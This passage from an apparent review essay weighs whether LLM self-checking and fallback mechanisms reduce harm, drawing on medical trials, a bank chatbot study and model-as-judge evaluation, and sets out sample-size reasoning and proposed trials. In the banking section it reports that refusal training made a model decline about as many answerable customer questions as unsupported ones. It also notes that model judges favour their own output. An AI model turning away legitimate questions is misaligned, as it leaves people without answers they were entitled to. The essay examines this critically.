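A second possibility is that the tool helps but the trial was too small to detect the benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. If the real reduction was about a quarter, as the adjusted figure suggests, a trial of this size would probably miss it. The researchers say that failures were rarer than they had expected, but the rate in the group without the tool was 2.0%, exactly what they had planned for. The bigger problem was that they planned for such a large effect. Very few interventions in ordinary clinics halve the failure rate, and this one was added to a network that already audited its clinicians' work.

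Hospital admissions and deaths matter more than return visits, but they were far too rare to compare, with 17 cases in the group without the tool and 14 in the group with it. Later simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial. The trial was also too small to rule out that the tool occasionally causes serious harm, though independent reviewers attributed no serious events to it.

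The 14-day follow-up may also have been too short to show a benefit. Untreated high blood pressure rarely causes a crisis within two weeks, so finding more cases would have made little difference to the results. But there is little sign that officers with the tool did find more. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults checked for it, compared with 5.5% for officers without the tool. Both groups diagnosed malnutrition in young children about equally often. A longer follow-up would still be useful, but these figures give no particular reason to expect a different result.

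The evidence that officers ignored good alerts is stronger. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% safe and appropriate and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was not justified in 71.6% of cases. The trial added no incentives for following alerts, although Penda's coaching campaign had made a clear difference a few weeks earlier.

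Officers in the comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. The trial started four days after the first study ended, at largely the same clinics, so some of these officers had probably used AI Consult for weeks. Among clinicians with the tool in the first study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them. If officers in the comparison group kept those habits after losing access, the difference between the groups would shrink. Officers in the two groups also worked in the same buildings and could talk to one another.

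Most errors that a doctor can find in a patient's notes probably don't affect the patient within two weeks. The first study implies that more than half of visits at Penda without the tool had a treatment error, yet treatment failed for only about one patient in 50. The two studies define their terms differently, so the comparison is rough. But many infections clear up whatever the clinician prescribes, and a missing follow-up plan doesn't harm a patient who recovers. A tool could therefore prevent many rated errors but very few treatment failures.

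AI Consult probably has a small benefit for patients or none, although the results are just compatible with it halving failures. When a self-checking system reduces rated errors by 13% or 16%, we can infer very little about how many people avoid harm.

### Reviewers who had seen the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, that tested whether ratings based on notes can be trusted. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then wrote a second version after receiving comments from a language model. A physician at the clinic independently examined the same patient, provided the actual treatment, and later judged both plans without being told which was which. The study is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

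Health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the model's comments. They liked the tool and said it had helped them give better care in 95% of visits. But the physicians found at least one error in 64.2% of the original plans, and this share fell by only 0.9 percentage points after the model's comments, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The comments reduced some omissions. The share of plans that left out a medicine the patient needed fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38.3%, and the share that left out instructions for the patient fell by 2.2 points from 41.1%. Both changes were statistically significant. But the comments had no effect on missed diagnoses, which affected 42.6% of plans, and the number of useless tests rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

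Three academic physicians also reviewed the written records of 59 of the cases, and two of them rated each case. They saw far more benefit than the physicians who had met the patients did.

| Problem in the plan (same 59 patients) | Academic reviewers: original plans | Academic reviewers: change with the model | Treating physicians: original plans | Treating physicians: change with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
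| Any error | 63.4% | −15.8 points | 93.2% | −3.6 points |
| Risk of short-term harm | 50.0% | −12.5 points | 90.5% | −5.0 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20.1% | −8.4 points | 47.1% | −6.5 points |

All three changes were statistically significant for the academic reviewers, but none were for the treating physicians. Judging from notes may well make the tool look better than it is, though the two groups roughly agree about long-term harm, and 59 patients are too few to be sure about the other two measures. The cases also aren't typical, because the researchers picked ones where the treating physician had given an extreme rating or changed it a lot between the two plans.

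Much of the disagreement seems to come from cases of uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to do more about it, and the academic reviewers gave this more credit than the treating physicians did. The reviewers may have better understood the long-term risks, or the physicians may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep taking the tablets.

Abaluck and colleagues offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. The results allowed them to check, without relying on anyone's opinion, whether the model had led health workers to test the right patients. The model led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, with one positive result in each group. It also led them to drop 31 malaria tests, one of which would have been positive.

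In that last case, the model had sensibly advised confirming that the malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug in the plan. A check on the model's answer would not have caught the error, because it came afterwards.

The health workers were also poor at telling good advice from bad. The model made about 3.8 suggestions per patient. GPT-5 judged that 53% of these would have brought the plan closer to the treating physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect, though a physician's plan is not always right. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of the ones they followed were helpful by this measure, only slightly better than the 53% expected from choosing at random. Having a person make the final decision is a weak safeguard in both settings, since Kenyan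 officers often ignored advice that experts thought was good and Nigerian health workers often accepted advice that a physician would not have given.

Nobody used the revised plans to treat a patient, so the trial measures the harm physicians expected rather than actual harm. The health workers also said they would normally have referred 77% of the patients in the trial to a physician.

### Doctors who leave out good advice

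Even well-qualified doctors make limited use of a strong model. Alongside their NOHARM benchmark, Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study of 101 general physicians in the US. Each wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's cases. They could use ordinary references but no AI for two cases, GPT-5.4 in a chat window for two, and anything they liked for the other two, including commercial clinical tools that retrieve documents.

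The physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. But they scored below many of the models working alone, and some didn't use the AI when they had it. Those who messaged GPT-5.4 sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more did not improve their scores. They often left out its appropriate recommendations. If they had added everything it suggested to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4, because their plans and its suggestions each included things the other lacked.

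These results are good evidence that AI can improve a written plan, but weaker evidence that it reduces harm, because no patients were involved and the benchmark's strict automatic marker scored the plans. A physician who would routinely arrange a follow-up visit but doesn't write it down loses points. Copying the model's longer list would raise that physician's score without changing what happens to the patient. As in Kenya and Nigeria, part of the measured gain could come from physicians writing more down.

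The study doesn't isolate the effect of a self-check either, because it didn't compare GPT-5.4, which answered the physicians' questions, with a version that reviewed its own replies. When physicians could choose their own resources, only some of those resources were associated with better scores, and these associations may reflect which physicians chose each resource.

### Members of the public

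People without medical training seem to gain even less. The evidence comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the Nature Medicine study mentioned earlier, in which chatbots did far better alone than with people using them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally choose. Each person worked through one of ten medical scenarios and had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as calling a GP or going to an urgent clinic.

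The people who used chatbots chose the right action less than 44% of the time, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. They did no better at this, or at naming a relevant condition, than the group that used ordinary sources such as a web search. The researchers had picked these three models for recognising the problem in nearly every case when given the full description, according to StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026).

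If a model is right about 95% of the time when it has all the facts, perfect self-evaluation could fix only the remaining 5%. Most of the failures arose in the exchange between the model and the person. Someone may leave out the symptom that matters, or receive the right answer along with two wrong ones and choose a wrong one. Checking a draft against its sources solves neither problem. Asking a clarifying question might help with the first, and giving one clear instruction might help with the second, but the study didn't test either fallback.

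The participants were pretending to be patients. People in real pain might describe it better or read the reply more carefully, but they might also be more frightened and less careful. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Still, the study compares what people decide with and without a chatbot, which almost no other study of public use does.

### A bank's system that learned to decline

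The best evidence on fallback in a working financial service comes from FinRAG-12B, a model that answers bank customers' questions from retrieved documents. More than 40 financial institutions now use it. In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained the model and what happened when a large US credit union used it. Most of them work for Backbase, the company behind the model.

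The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B, a free model from Google, on 98,648 examples. In 17,795 of these, a real customer's question came with passages that were on the right topic but did not contain the answer, and the model was trained to reply "I don't know". The paper gives this share as 22% of the training examples, but it is 18% according to the paper's table. The researchers tried different proportions and report that the model made up answers when there were too few such examples and declined questions it could have answered when there were too many.

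In a test on 258 questions from three institutions, FinRAG-12B declined to answer 12.0%, the original Gemma model 4.3%, and GPT-4.1 20.2%. The paper presents 12.0% as the right balance. But it doesn't report how many of the questions lacked an answer, so we can't tell from these rates which model declined the right ones.

In a more informative comparison from the same paper, a version of the trained model declined 13.2% of the questions, or about 34, but only 56% of those refusals were correct. That makes about 19 correct refusals and 15 incorrect ones. The original Gemma model declined only about 11 questions, so it must have answered at least eight that it should have declined. The training therefore stopped some unsupported answers, but it also led the model to turn away a similar number of customers whose questions the documents did answer.

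In a real-world test at the credit union over seven months in 2025, Katerenchuk and colleagues compared 2,253 questions that FinRAG-12B handled with 1,044 that an older model handled. Both models used the same search system and documents.

| Measure | Older model | FinRAG-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions resolved | 77.4% | 84.5% |
| Questions left unresolved | 20.7% | 13.7% |
| Satisfied customers | 59.5% | 62.9% |

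The rise in resolved questions was statistically significant, but the rise in satisfaction was not. Neither outcome measures harm, and the researchers did not report how many answers were wrong, how many customers complained, or whether anyone paid a fee or lost money because of an answer.

A resolved question here is roughly one that didn't need a member of staff, so a confident wrong answer can count as resolving it. The paper's example of a risky question is how much a customer would pay to clear a mortgage early. If the system wrongly said there was no penalty, the customer would probably leave satisfied and find out only when the charge arrived. A correct "I don't know" would score worse on both measures, so they reward guessing, as ordinary benchmarks do.

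The comparison also can't show what the refusal training contributed. FinRAG-12B differs from the older model in its size, base model and all of its training, and the paper doesn't describe randomly assigning customers to the two models. To isolate the effect of the refusal training, the credit union would have had to run FinRAG-12B with and without it.

### Reported losses

The other evidence about money is weaker still. Nobody acted on the answers in Saturn's UK test, the Air Canada case documents only one customer's loss, and DECTA's survey didn't measure what a blocked payment had cost people.

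A survey could ask people whether a chatbot's financial advice had lost them money. If a fifth of respondents reported losing more than $100, that would suggest that people act on the advice, but it would be weak evidence that the chatbot was at fault. Someone who followed sound advice to buy shares would also report a loss if the market fell. Someone who missed a tax allowance because the chatbot never mentioned it might not know they had lost anything. The survey would also have no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether respondents would have lost as much by following a friend or a website. Some may have gained more than they lost. If the company that ran the survey sold financial advice or a rival product, it would have an interest in a high figure.

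None of this would show whether self-evaluation or fallback made a difference, because respondents don't know whether the chatbot checked its answer. Banks and pension providers are better placed to find out, because they already record charges, refunds and complaints and could match these to the conversations that came before them.

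## What evidence would show that a mechanism reduces harm?

The most direct evidence would come from a randomised trial that gives some people a system with the mechanism switched on and others the same system with it switched off, then counts how many people in each group are harmed. Such a trial is slow and needs thousands of people, so faster, smaller tests should come first, because they can rule out mechanisms that don't work.

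| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test: the same questions with the mechanism on and off | Whether fewer answers are wrong | Whether the errors removed are the harmful ones |
| Paired test in which blinded experts grade severity | Whether fewer answers are harmful | Whether anyone would have acted on them |
| Silent running on live questions | How often the mechanism would catch errors and raise false alarms in real use | What people do when the system declines |
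| Randomised trial that follows people | Whether fewer people come to harm | Effects on very rare harms, or in other settings |
| Monitoring after release | Which rare or new failures occur | Whether the mechanism caused a change |

Monitoring is in the last row because it starts last. It is weaker than a trial on cause and effect.

### A fair comparison with the mechanism off

In a good paired test, both versions use the same model, documents, search program and instructions, and only the mechanism differs. If a system has a self-check, a rewriting step and a fallback, researchers should switch each one on and off separately. If a mechanism uses extra computing, they should also compare it with an alternative that uses the same amount, such as a vote among several independent answers. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this kind of voting did better than debate between models.

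The questions should come from real users, in their own words. Some should have no answer in the documents, and others should come with a passage that is false, outdated or about a different case. Researchers may have to add questions of these kinds to get enough. They should report the results for added questions separately, because a test set full of planted errors is a poor guide to the error rate in ordinary use.

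Here are invented results for 1,000 questions.

| | Mechanism on: not harmful | Mechanism on: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism off: not harmful | 908 | 12 |
| Mechanism off: harmful | 50 | 30 |

Harmful answers fall from 80 to 42. The table also shows that the mechanism corrected 50 harmful answers but made 12 harmless ones harmful, which can't be seen from the totals alone. Only these 62 changed results are evidence about the mechanism's effect, and a split of 50 to 12 is far too uneven to be chance. But suppose only eight of the 62 changes involve severe errors, with six removed and two created. If the mechanism made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 29% of the time. The test would then show that the mechanism reduces harmful answers, but not whether it reduces severe ones.

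Researchers should report results separately for groups at higher risk, such as people on blood thinners, because harm can fall overall while rising in these groups. With many groups and several measures of harm, at least one result will usually look better by chance. Registering the main measure, the groups and the analysis in advance prevents researchers from choosing the most flattering result afterwards.

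### Counting the people who got no answer

Many evaluations leave declined questions out of the error rate, which makes any system that declines look better. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the checker stops 148 drafts and 24 of the remaining 852 answers are harmful, so the harmful share of delivered answers falls from 8% to 2.8%.

The checker didn't change the 852 answers it let through, so the same 24 would have been harmful without it. Any benefit comes from turning away the other 148 people, whom the calculation leaves out. If 30 of them came to equal harm in another way, the total would be 54 in 1,000, or 5.4%. That is still lower than 8%, but the reduction is only half as large as the one calculated from the 852 answers alone.

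To show that a mechanism reduces harm, researchers need to record an outcome for every question the system declines. In a paired test, experts can grade the fallback message on the same scale as the answers, including harm from what it leaves out. In live use, researchers have to contact the people whose questions the system declined and ask what they did next.

### Grading harm without knowing which version wrote the answer

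Expert ratings are easy to bias, for example through the order in which raters read the answers. In the Nigerian trial by Abaluck and colleagues, a software fault meant that for the first few weeks, the physicians rating the care plans always saw the original before the version revised after the model's comments. Once the fault was fixed and the order was random, physicians were 2.7 percentage points more likely to find an error in whichever plan they read first. That estimate is uncertain, but it is three times the 0.9-point improvement from the model's comments. If the fault had continued, the reading order could have produced most of an apparent benefit. The researchers left the affected patients out of the ratings, which reduced the sample from 660 to 491.

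Hiding the labels doesn't fully blind the raters either. The physicians guessed which plan had used the model somewhat more often than chance, and they tended to rate a plan more favourably when they thought it had used the model. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results. Raters of self-checking systems will probably find guessing easier, because checked answers often contain more caveats. Researchers should ask raters to guess which answers were checked, and should report how often the guesses were right.

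Severity needs a scale with a clear meaning. NOHARM has grades from mild to severe, while Abaluck and colleagues also had physicians estimate how much healthy life a patient would lose under each plan. Under the original plans, patients would have lost an average of about 1,018 hours, or 42 days. The model's comments reduced this by 147 hours, but the published margin of error runs from 840 hours saved to 545 more hours lost. This average describes harm better than a count of errors does, but it can depend heavily on a few patients at risk of death or disability, so measuring it requires far more patients.

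Raters also need to agree. A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *Cloud-Based and Locally Deployed Language Models in Nursing and Health Care*, experts from several disciplines rated models on 27 specific items without knowing which model they were rating, and their average alpha was 0.759. But high agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right. In the Nigerian trial, the academic reviewers saw more benefit from the model than the treating physicians did, and the study doesn't show which group was right.

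### What zero severe errors in 3,000 answers means

Suppose experts grade 3,000 answers and find no severe errors. If the true rate is r, the chance of that result is (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.001, so the researchers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. When graders find no severe errors, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of answers. A single severe error among the 3,000 answers would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 1,000.

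A rate of 1 severe error in 1,000 answers is not obviously safe. More than 200 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to the OpenAI figure quoted earlier. If each asked one question, that rate would mean more than 200,000 severe errors a week.

The calculation also requires 3,000 separate questions. Asking 600 questions five times each is not equivalent, because a model that answers a question correctly once will usually do so again. The experts must also notice the errors. If they miss 30% of severe errors, the 3,000 answers count as only 2,100, and the limit rises to 1.4 in 1,000.

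Showing that a mechanism reduces a rare error takes even more answers. If the versions with and without the mechanism answered different questions, researchers would need about 47,000 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. A paired test, in which both versions answer the same questions, needs about 16,000 questions, assuming the mechanism never creates a severe error. But experts would have to grade both sets of answers, about 32,000 in total, which is more than a panel of five doctors would read.

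### Can a language model do the grading?

A language model can grade that many answers in a few hours. Whether it can recognise harm is much less certain.

*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) proposes using several models together to judge how harmful an answer is. One small open model, Ministral-14B, answered 3,000 questions from three sets of medical questions. Five models then scored each answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm: informational, social, psychological, autonomy, economic, privacy and epistemic. The system takes the median score for each kind and labels the answer "Critical" if any median reaches 0.4.

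The median is a sensible choice because one or two odd jurors can't decide the result, though it can't correct a mistake that most of the jurors share. The jurors differed greatly. Scores for informational harm (mostly factual errors and missing clinical information) from Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, averaged only 40% of the whole jury's. Pairwise correlations between jurors ranged from 0.23 to 0.53. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa also cite work by Nasser that found an alpha of only 0.042 between model judges, which is almost no agreement.

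The jury labelled 13.4% of the answers to MedQA's licensing questions Critical, compared with 9.0% and 2.9% for the other two sets. These percentages do not measure how often answers were harmful.

- No doctor labelled any of the answers, so nobody knows how many Critical labels are correct. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa say that one of their own two worked examples may be a false alarm.
- The instructions told jurors that a score between 0.2 and 0.5 meant "acceptable", with minor concerns. An answer that three jurors scored at 0.4 was therefore acceptable by their instructions and Critical by the final rule.
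- Ministral-14B was also a juror, so it graded its own answers. It was the most lenient of the five, with an average score of 0.072 against 0.158 for the strictest. It may simply be a lenient judge. To find out, researchers would have to let it grade another model's answers too.
- Ministral-14B returned nothing for 98 of the 1,000 MedQA questions, and the researchers left those out. The Critical share of all 1,000 would be 12.1% if none of the empty replies counted as Critical and 21.9% if all of them did.

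The jury may still be useful for choosing which answers a doctor should read first. It is less suited to questions about money, because its economic category covers things like unnecessary tests and advice that ignores the cost of treatment. To judge a wrong statement about pension tax, the jurors would need new instructions and examples.

Model judges can also favour answers for reasons unrelated to quality. Research that Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite found that GPT-4 matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time, but that the order and length of answers affected model judges' grades, and that the judges favoured their own output. If the same model rewrites the drafts and grades them, it may therefore give higher grades to its own style and make the rewriting look safer than it is. In the first Kenyan study, GPT-4.1's grades showed a larger benefit than doctors' grades did, although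 that study can't show why.

A judge can get the amount of harm wrong and still measure the difference between two versions correctly. When Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the Nigerian care plans, its ratings showed much more harm than the physicians' ratings did, but both sets of ratings showed that the model's comments made little difference.

When harmful answers are rare, false alarms can hide a real improvement. Suppose a judge detects 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and a mechanism halves the true rate of harmful answers from 2% to 1%.

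| | True harmful rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism off | 2% | 1.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Mechanism on | 1% | 0.8% | 4.95% | 5.75% |

The number of answers the judge flags would fall by only 12%. A better plan is to have experts read every answer the judge flags, plus a random sample of those it passes. For 3,000 answers from the version without the mechanism, they would read the 195 flagged answers and confirm 48 as harmful. They would use the sample to estimate how many harmful answers the judge missed, which is 12 in this example. Even a sample of 300 would contain only one or two of these, so the estimate would be rough.

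Before using a judge, researchers should compare its judgments with those of experts on answers from the system with and without the mechanism. They need to check whether the judge makes the same mistakes about both versions, as well as how often it agrees with the experts overall.

### What researchers have been measuring

Three reviews from 2026 show how rarely health researchers collect this kind of evidence. The most relevant, *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* by Zhao, Miao and colleagues, covers 157 studies of retrieval systems in health care published or posted between January 2024 and May 2026. In 140 of them, researchers tested the system only offline, away from clinical work. The table shows how many studies in each setting formally assessed safety. Some studies appear in more than one row.

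| Setting | Studies | Studies that formally assessed safety |
|---|---|---|
| Offline only | 140 | 39 |
| Pilot in a workflow, or user study | 17 | 6 |
| Prospective clinical study | 2 | 1 |
| Real deployment or monitoring | 3 | 1 |

About half of the studies that assessed safety relied mainly on a broad score for safety or harm. Only ten of the 157 studies based their main safety test on a more specific clinical measure, such as dangerous drug combinations, missed emergencies, or whether the system refused or escalated when it should.

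The gaps also affect self-evaluation directly. In 116 studies, researchers did not check whether the retrieved evidence supported the answers. Only nine studies tested how the system handled conflicting evidence. Forty-seven studies tested the search separately. In the rest, the results can't show whether a better final answer came from the search, the instructions or the model. Of the 41 studies that used a model as a judge, 15 reported at least one measure to control its bias.

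Human ratings have their own weaknesses. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated models' answers about health. Most panels had five or fewer members, often from a single specialty, and researchers commonly wrote their own scoring rules. Two studies that both report "safety" may therefore have measured different things. In Zhao and colleagues' review, only 26 of the 94 studies with human raters reported how well the raters agreed.

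*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) looked more broadly at 247 studies of language models in health care. Of these, 57.9% measured accuracy and 9.3% measured the control of harmful information. The search dates from January 2025, and the team used a model to sort the measures into categories without having people check the result. The 9.3% can't be compared with the 28.7% of retrieval studies that Zhao and colleagues found had assessed safety, because the two reviews defined their categories differently.

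None of these reviews shows that the systems are dangerous. They show that most studies couldn't have detected it if they were.

### Running the mechanism silently

In silent running, the mechanism works on live questions but users don't see its verdicts. Korom and colleagues used this method in Kenya to record the alerts that the tool would have shown to clinicians who didn't have it. Chatbot developers could log every draft that a new check would have stopped, while the system keeps answering as before. Experts could then grade those drafts and a sample of the drafts it would have let through.

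Silent running, in which a check runs on real questions without affecting the answers, measures how the check performs in ordinary use. A check that did well on exam questions may flag a third of real questions because people misspell the names of medicines. Silent running also shows how many people the system would hand over to a pharmacist each day, and at what hours.

Some of the logged drafts are dangerous and have already reached users, which creates an ethical problem. A pharmacist should review the silent check's most serious flags the same day, such as an answer that tells someone on warfarin to take ibuprofen, and contact the user if needed. For a system that isn't yet public, it is safer to have staff answer the questions while the system writes drafts in the background, with and without the mechanism, so that nobody depends on either draft.

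A test that runs the mechanism in the background, without showing users its refusals, can't show how people would react to them. Someone who sees a refusal may phone a pharmacist, guess, or rephrase the question until the system answers.

### How many people a trial needs

Treatment failed for about 2.0% of patients in the Kenyan trial's comparison group. Suppose a mechanism could lower this to 1.5%, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the change with the usual two-sided 5% test. The number of people needed in each group is:

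n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.020 and p₂ is 0.015, and 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. The result is about 10,800 people per group.

This assumes that each person's result is independent of the others. In Kenya, each clinician saw about 94 patients, and patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. If the intracluster correlation, which measures this similarity, is 0.01 (an assumed value), the researchers must multiply the sample by 1 + (94 − 1) × 0.01, or 1.93. They would then need about 20,800 patients and 220 clinicians in each group.

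Adding patients can't fully make up for a shortage of clinicians. With the same correlation, 52 clinicians can never provide more information than 52/0.01, or 5,200, independent patients, even if each sees thousands. So a trial with about 50 clinicians per group, like the one by Agweyu and colleagues, could not reach the required 10,800 by running longer. A chatbot for the public avoids much of this problem because the software can assign each user at random.

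Dropout matters more when harm is rare. Agweyu and colleagues lost contact with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other group. That gap of 32 patients is four times the eight-patient difference in treatment failures. A temporary software fault also gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool, though it affected only 45 visits. In a trial of a hidden self-check, such a fault could easily go unnoticed for weeks, so researchers need to check the logs from the first day.

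### Watching for harm after release

A trial with 20,000 people will probably miss a harm that affects one in 50,000. Only ordinary use involves enough people to reveal it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that operators log incidents, record which version gave each answer, periodically retest the search and the evidence for answers, and decide in advance what would make them withdraw a version. Nobody has yet tested these suggestions as a checklist.

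Incident reports undercount harm, because a person who bleeds after taking ibuprofen may never connect the bleeding with a chatbot's advice. Trends are also hard to interpret. If complaints fall after a bank adds a fallback, the answers may have improved, or customers may have stopped using the chatbot. The bank can learn more by switching the fallback on at different branches in random order, so that during the rollout some customers have it and others don't.

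### Measuring lost money

For questions about money, the best main outcome is probably how much money a person lost compared with acting on a correct answer. Suppose a saver withdraws a pension early on the system's advice and pays a £17,500 charge, but saves £900 in loan interest by having the money early. Compared with waiting, they have lost £16,600.

The comparison should use only what an adviser could have known when giving the advice. Otherwise, good advice to buy shares counts as a loss whenever the market falls. Tax, fees and benefits are much easier to study than investments because the rules fix the correct amount.

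| Measure | Where the data come from | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Money lost against a correct answer | An adviser's calculation for each person | Losses that appear years later |
| Penalties and avoidable charges | Provider and tax records | Money the person never claimed |
| Complaints upheld | The firm or an ombudsman | People who don't notice a loss or don't complain |
| Missed claims | A check of what a random sample of people were entitled to | People whose records are incomplete |
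| Cost of being turned away | Adviser's fees and days of delay | Stress and abandoned plans |

Missed claims deserve particular attention because they are errors of omission, which rarely show up among penalties or complaints.

Losses are also very uneven, so a trial needs more customers. Suppose 1% of customers lose £5,000 each and a fallback halves the share who lose money. Detecting the fall in average loss would take about 4,700 customers per group. If half of those who lose money lost £500 and the other half £9,500, the average would be the same, but the trial would need about 8,500 customers per group. Researchers should report both the average loss and the share of people who lost more than a fixed amount, since £500 can be a disaster for someone with no savings.

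### What regulators ask for

Regulators mostly require firms to manage risk and watch for problems. Matsuoka and colleagues describe the EU's AI Act as requiring risk assessment, transparency, conformity checks and monitoring after release for high-risk systems, which include many in health care. None of these duties is to test the same system with a safety mechanism on and off. Most of them also don't apply yet, because a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

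In the US, the Food and Drug Administration expects makers of AI medical devices to manage safety and effectiveness throughout a product's life. Whether a chatbot counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for, so these rules may not cover a general chatbot that people ask about warfarin. The World Health Organization has published guidance on safety and accountability, but it isn't binding. CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI set standards for reporting and planning trials of AI, which help readers judge a trial but don't require companies to run one.

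Financial rules come closer to requiring evidence of outcomes. The UK's Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority enforces, requires firms to monitor whether retail customers are getting good outcomes. A pension provider could meet that duty with some of the measures in the table above, but the duty doesn't require a controlled comparison. The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk, but a chatbot that explains pension tax would probably fall outside those categories.

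### A trial for health

A national health service could run this trial on a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from official leaflets. It would invite adults who take a blood thinner, because a wrong answer is more dangerous for them than for most users. The software would assign each person to one of two versions of the chatbot for the whole trial. Both versions would use the same model and leaflets and show a fixed message about emergencies, but only one would check its draft answers and hand the question to a pharmacist when a draft failed the check.

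The main outcome would be a bleed or another medicine-related problem that led to urgent care within 30 days. Researchers would find these events by checking health records and phoning every participant, including people the system had turned away. Two doctors who didn't know which version a person had used would judge each event. If 2.0% of people had such a problem without the mechanism and 1.5% with it, the trial would need 10,800 people per group, or 12,000 if one in ten dropped out.

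That may be too optimistic, because most bleeds in people on blood thinners have nothing to do with a chatbot. If wrong answers caused a tenth of these bleeds, even a perfect mechanism could only lower the rate from 2.0% to 1.8%, and detecting that would take about 73,000 people per group. The trial should therefore also record whether people took a medicine that their leaflet warned against. This is a surrogate outcome (a measure that stands in for harm), but it is much closer to harm than a rating of the answer. Detecting a fall in this outcome from 10% to 8% would take only about 3,200 people per group.

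An independent board would monitor the results and could stop the trial early. To learn whether any benefit came from the check or the handover, the researchers would need a third group whose version of the system rewrote faulty drafts but never declined to answer.

### A trial for money

A large pension provider could test the fallback with customers who ask its chatbot about taking money out. It would randomly assign each customer to a version with or without the fallback and follow them until their tax for that year was settled. With their consent, it would combine its own records of withdrawals and transfers with their tax records.

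Advisers who didn't know which version a customer had used would work out the customer's best option on the day of the question, then calculate how much the customer's actual decision had cost compared with that option. They would add any adviser's fee the customer paid after being turned away. On the assumptions above, the trial would need about 8,500 customers per group, and more if very large losses were common.

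The provider couldn't knowingly let a customer make a ruinous withdrawal, so staff in both groups would review any request likely to trigger a large charge and warn the customer before paying out. Those warnings would prevent some of the losses the trial is meant to measure, so the researchers would separately record what each customer had asked to do and what it would have cost without the warning.
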